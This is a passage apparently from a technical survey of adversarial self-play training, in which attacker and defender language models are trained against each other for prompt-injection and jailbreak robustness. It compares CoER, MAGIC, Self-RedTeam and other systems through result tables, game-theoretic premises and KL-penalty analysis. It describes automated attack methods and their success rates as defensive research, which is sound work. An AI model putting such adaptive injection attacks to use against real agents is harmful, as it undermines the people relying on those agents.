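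| Mixture that the new model trains against | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All past models with equal weight | Fictitious play |
| Only the newest model | Alternating best response |
| An equilibrium of the game between stored models | Double oracle |

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which also studies prompt injection, makes the most direct comparison between keeping and discarding past opponents. Its attacker can insert several injections during one task and revise later ones after seeing how the defender reacted. Training keeps up to four earlier versions of the attacker and four of the defender. In 40% of the training runs with an attack, the two current models play each other. In 50%, a current model plays an earlier opponent, and the other 10% use fixed attacks.

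This is only a rough version of fictitious play. The system uses a small sample of four past versions, favouring those that earned high rewards instead of weighting all of them equally. Zhang and colleagues cite as motivation PSRO and prioritised fictitious self-play, which also weights some past opponents more than others.

| Defender | Successful attacks | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
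| Before training | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained against current opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained against current and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training against past opponents lowered the attack success rate by a little over two percentage points, which is small compared with the overall effect of adversarial training. The reported variation comes from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so the difference between two training runs could be partly luck. In a separate ablation with single evaluations, safe completion rose from 51.7% to 52.2% when only the defender trained against past opponents, to 52.7% when only the attacker did, and to 54.1% when both did.

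Stored attackers were more useful in the final stage. Zhang and colleagues had them attack two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and fine-tuned the defender on these demonstrations. Attacks then succeeded 0.25% of the time, compared with 9.0% in the same test when the demonstrations were made with fixed attacks. This comparison does not show whether the newest attacker alone would have worked as well.

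ARLAS, a 2025 system for web agents, also trains its defender against earlier attackers, but Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison with training against only the latest attacker.

### Checking the premises

The table shows how each training method compares with Robinson's premises.

| | Payoff | Opponents in training | Test of distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Zero-sum core with extra terms | Current version | None |
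| *MAGIC* | Zero-sum core with an attacker's bonus | Current version | Saved attackers against saved defenders |
| Paulus and colleagues | Not zero-sum | Moving average of recent weights | None |
| Wallace and colleagues | Usually not zero-sum | Several defenders | Saved attackers against saved defenders |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not zero-sum | Current and past versions | New attacker training against the final defender |

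A game with extra reward terms can have the same best responses as a zero-sum game. In *MAGIC*, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's reward plus a bonus for following a required format. Subtracting the bonus from the defender's reward would make the game exactly zero-sum without changing the best responses, because only the attacker controls the format. The bonus therefore does not prevent Robinson's theorem from applying.

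Self-RedTeam has a similar bonus for the attacker, but it also rewards the defender for the format of its responses, which the attacker's prompts can influence. Liu and colleagues propose treating these extra terms as limits on the players' policies and state that their safety theorem still holds unchanged. The proof does not quite work under these limits, because it relies on an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses everything. The limits require the attacker to remain capable of writing benign prompts and forbid the defender from refusing benign requests. A repaired proof would need an allowed defender that is safe on harmful prompts and still answers benign ones, which is much harder to guarantee than a defender that always refuses.

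These systems also penalise a model for moving away from its original version, which keeps its language natural. In the case of one prompt and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the defender's best response is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the logit response from earlier, weighted by the original model's probabilities. If safe responses score 1 more than unsafe ones and $\beta=0.1$, the best-response policy divides the original model's odds of an unsafe response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That is enough if the original model was unsafe half the time. But if it gave a safe response only once in a million samples, the best-response policy would still be unsafe about 98% of the time. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in Self-RedTeam, the penalty would matter only if safe responses were far rarer.

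Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum game because an attacker that gains whatever the defender loses can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to help with harmful requests or refuse benign ones. In Zhang and colleagues' game, the attacker gains from making the defender's task fail only if the injection also succeeds. These choices may produce more useful attacks, but Robinson's theorem no longer applies. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in a game that is not zero-sum.

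Each project ends with a single defender instead of a random draw from past defenders. The single defender would do at least as well if one network could learn the best response to every prompt, because it sees the prompt before it answers. If the network's capacity is limited, a mixture could still help, as it can for image classifiers.

Paulus and colleagues train both players on prompts and responses generated by copies of the two models whose weights are moving averages. Without this averaging, the harmful response rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, a larger change than they saw from holding the attacker fixed or changing the judge. They suggest that averaging prevents the models from overfitting to recent changes. Their average differs from the one in Robinson's theorem because it combines weights instead of strategies and the influence of old versions soon fades.

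None of the five projects measures the duality gap. *MAGIC* tests saved attackers against saved defenders and concludes from the stable results that the game reaches an equilibrium. But the results would also stabilize if the attacker's training had stalled. The 54.7% success rate of an outside attack method suggests that it had, although a different judge scored that test.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring the attacker's side of the gap. They froze their final defender and trained the attacker further against it, but the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. This may reflect the weakness of the search more than the strength of the defender, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets very little feedback to learn from. When four saved attackers each made two attempts per task, at least one attempt succeeded on 5.0% of tasks. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark where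 GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the success rate was 14.1%.
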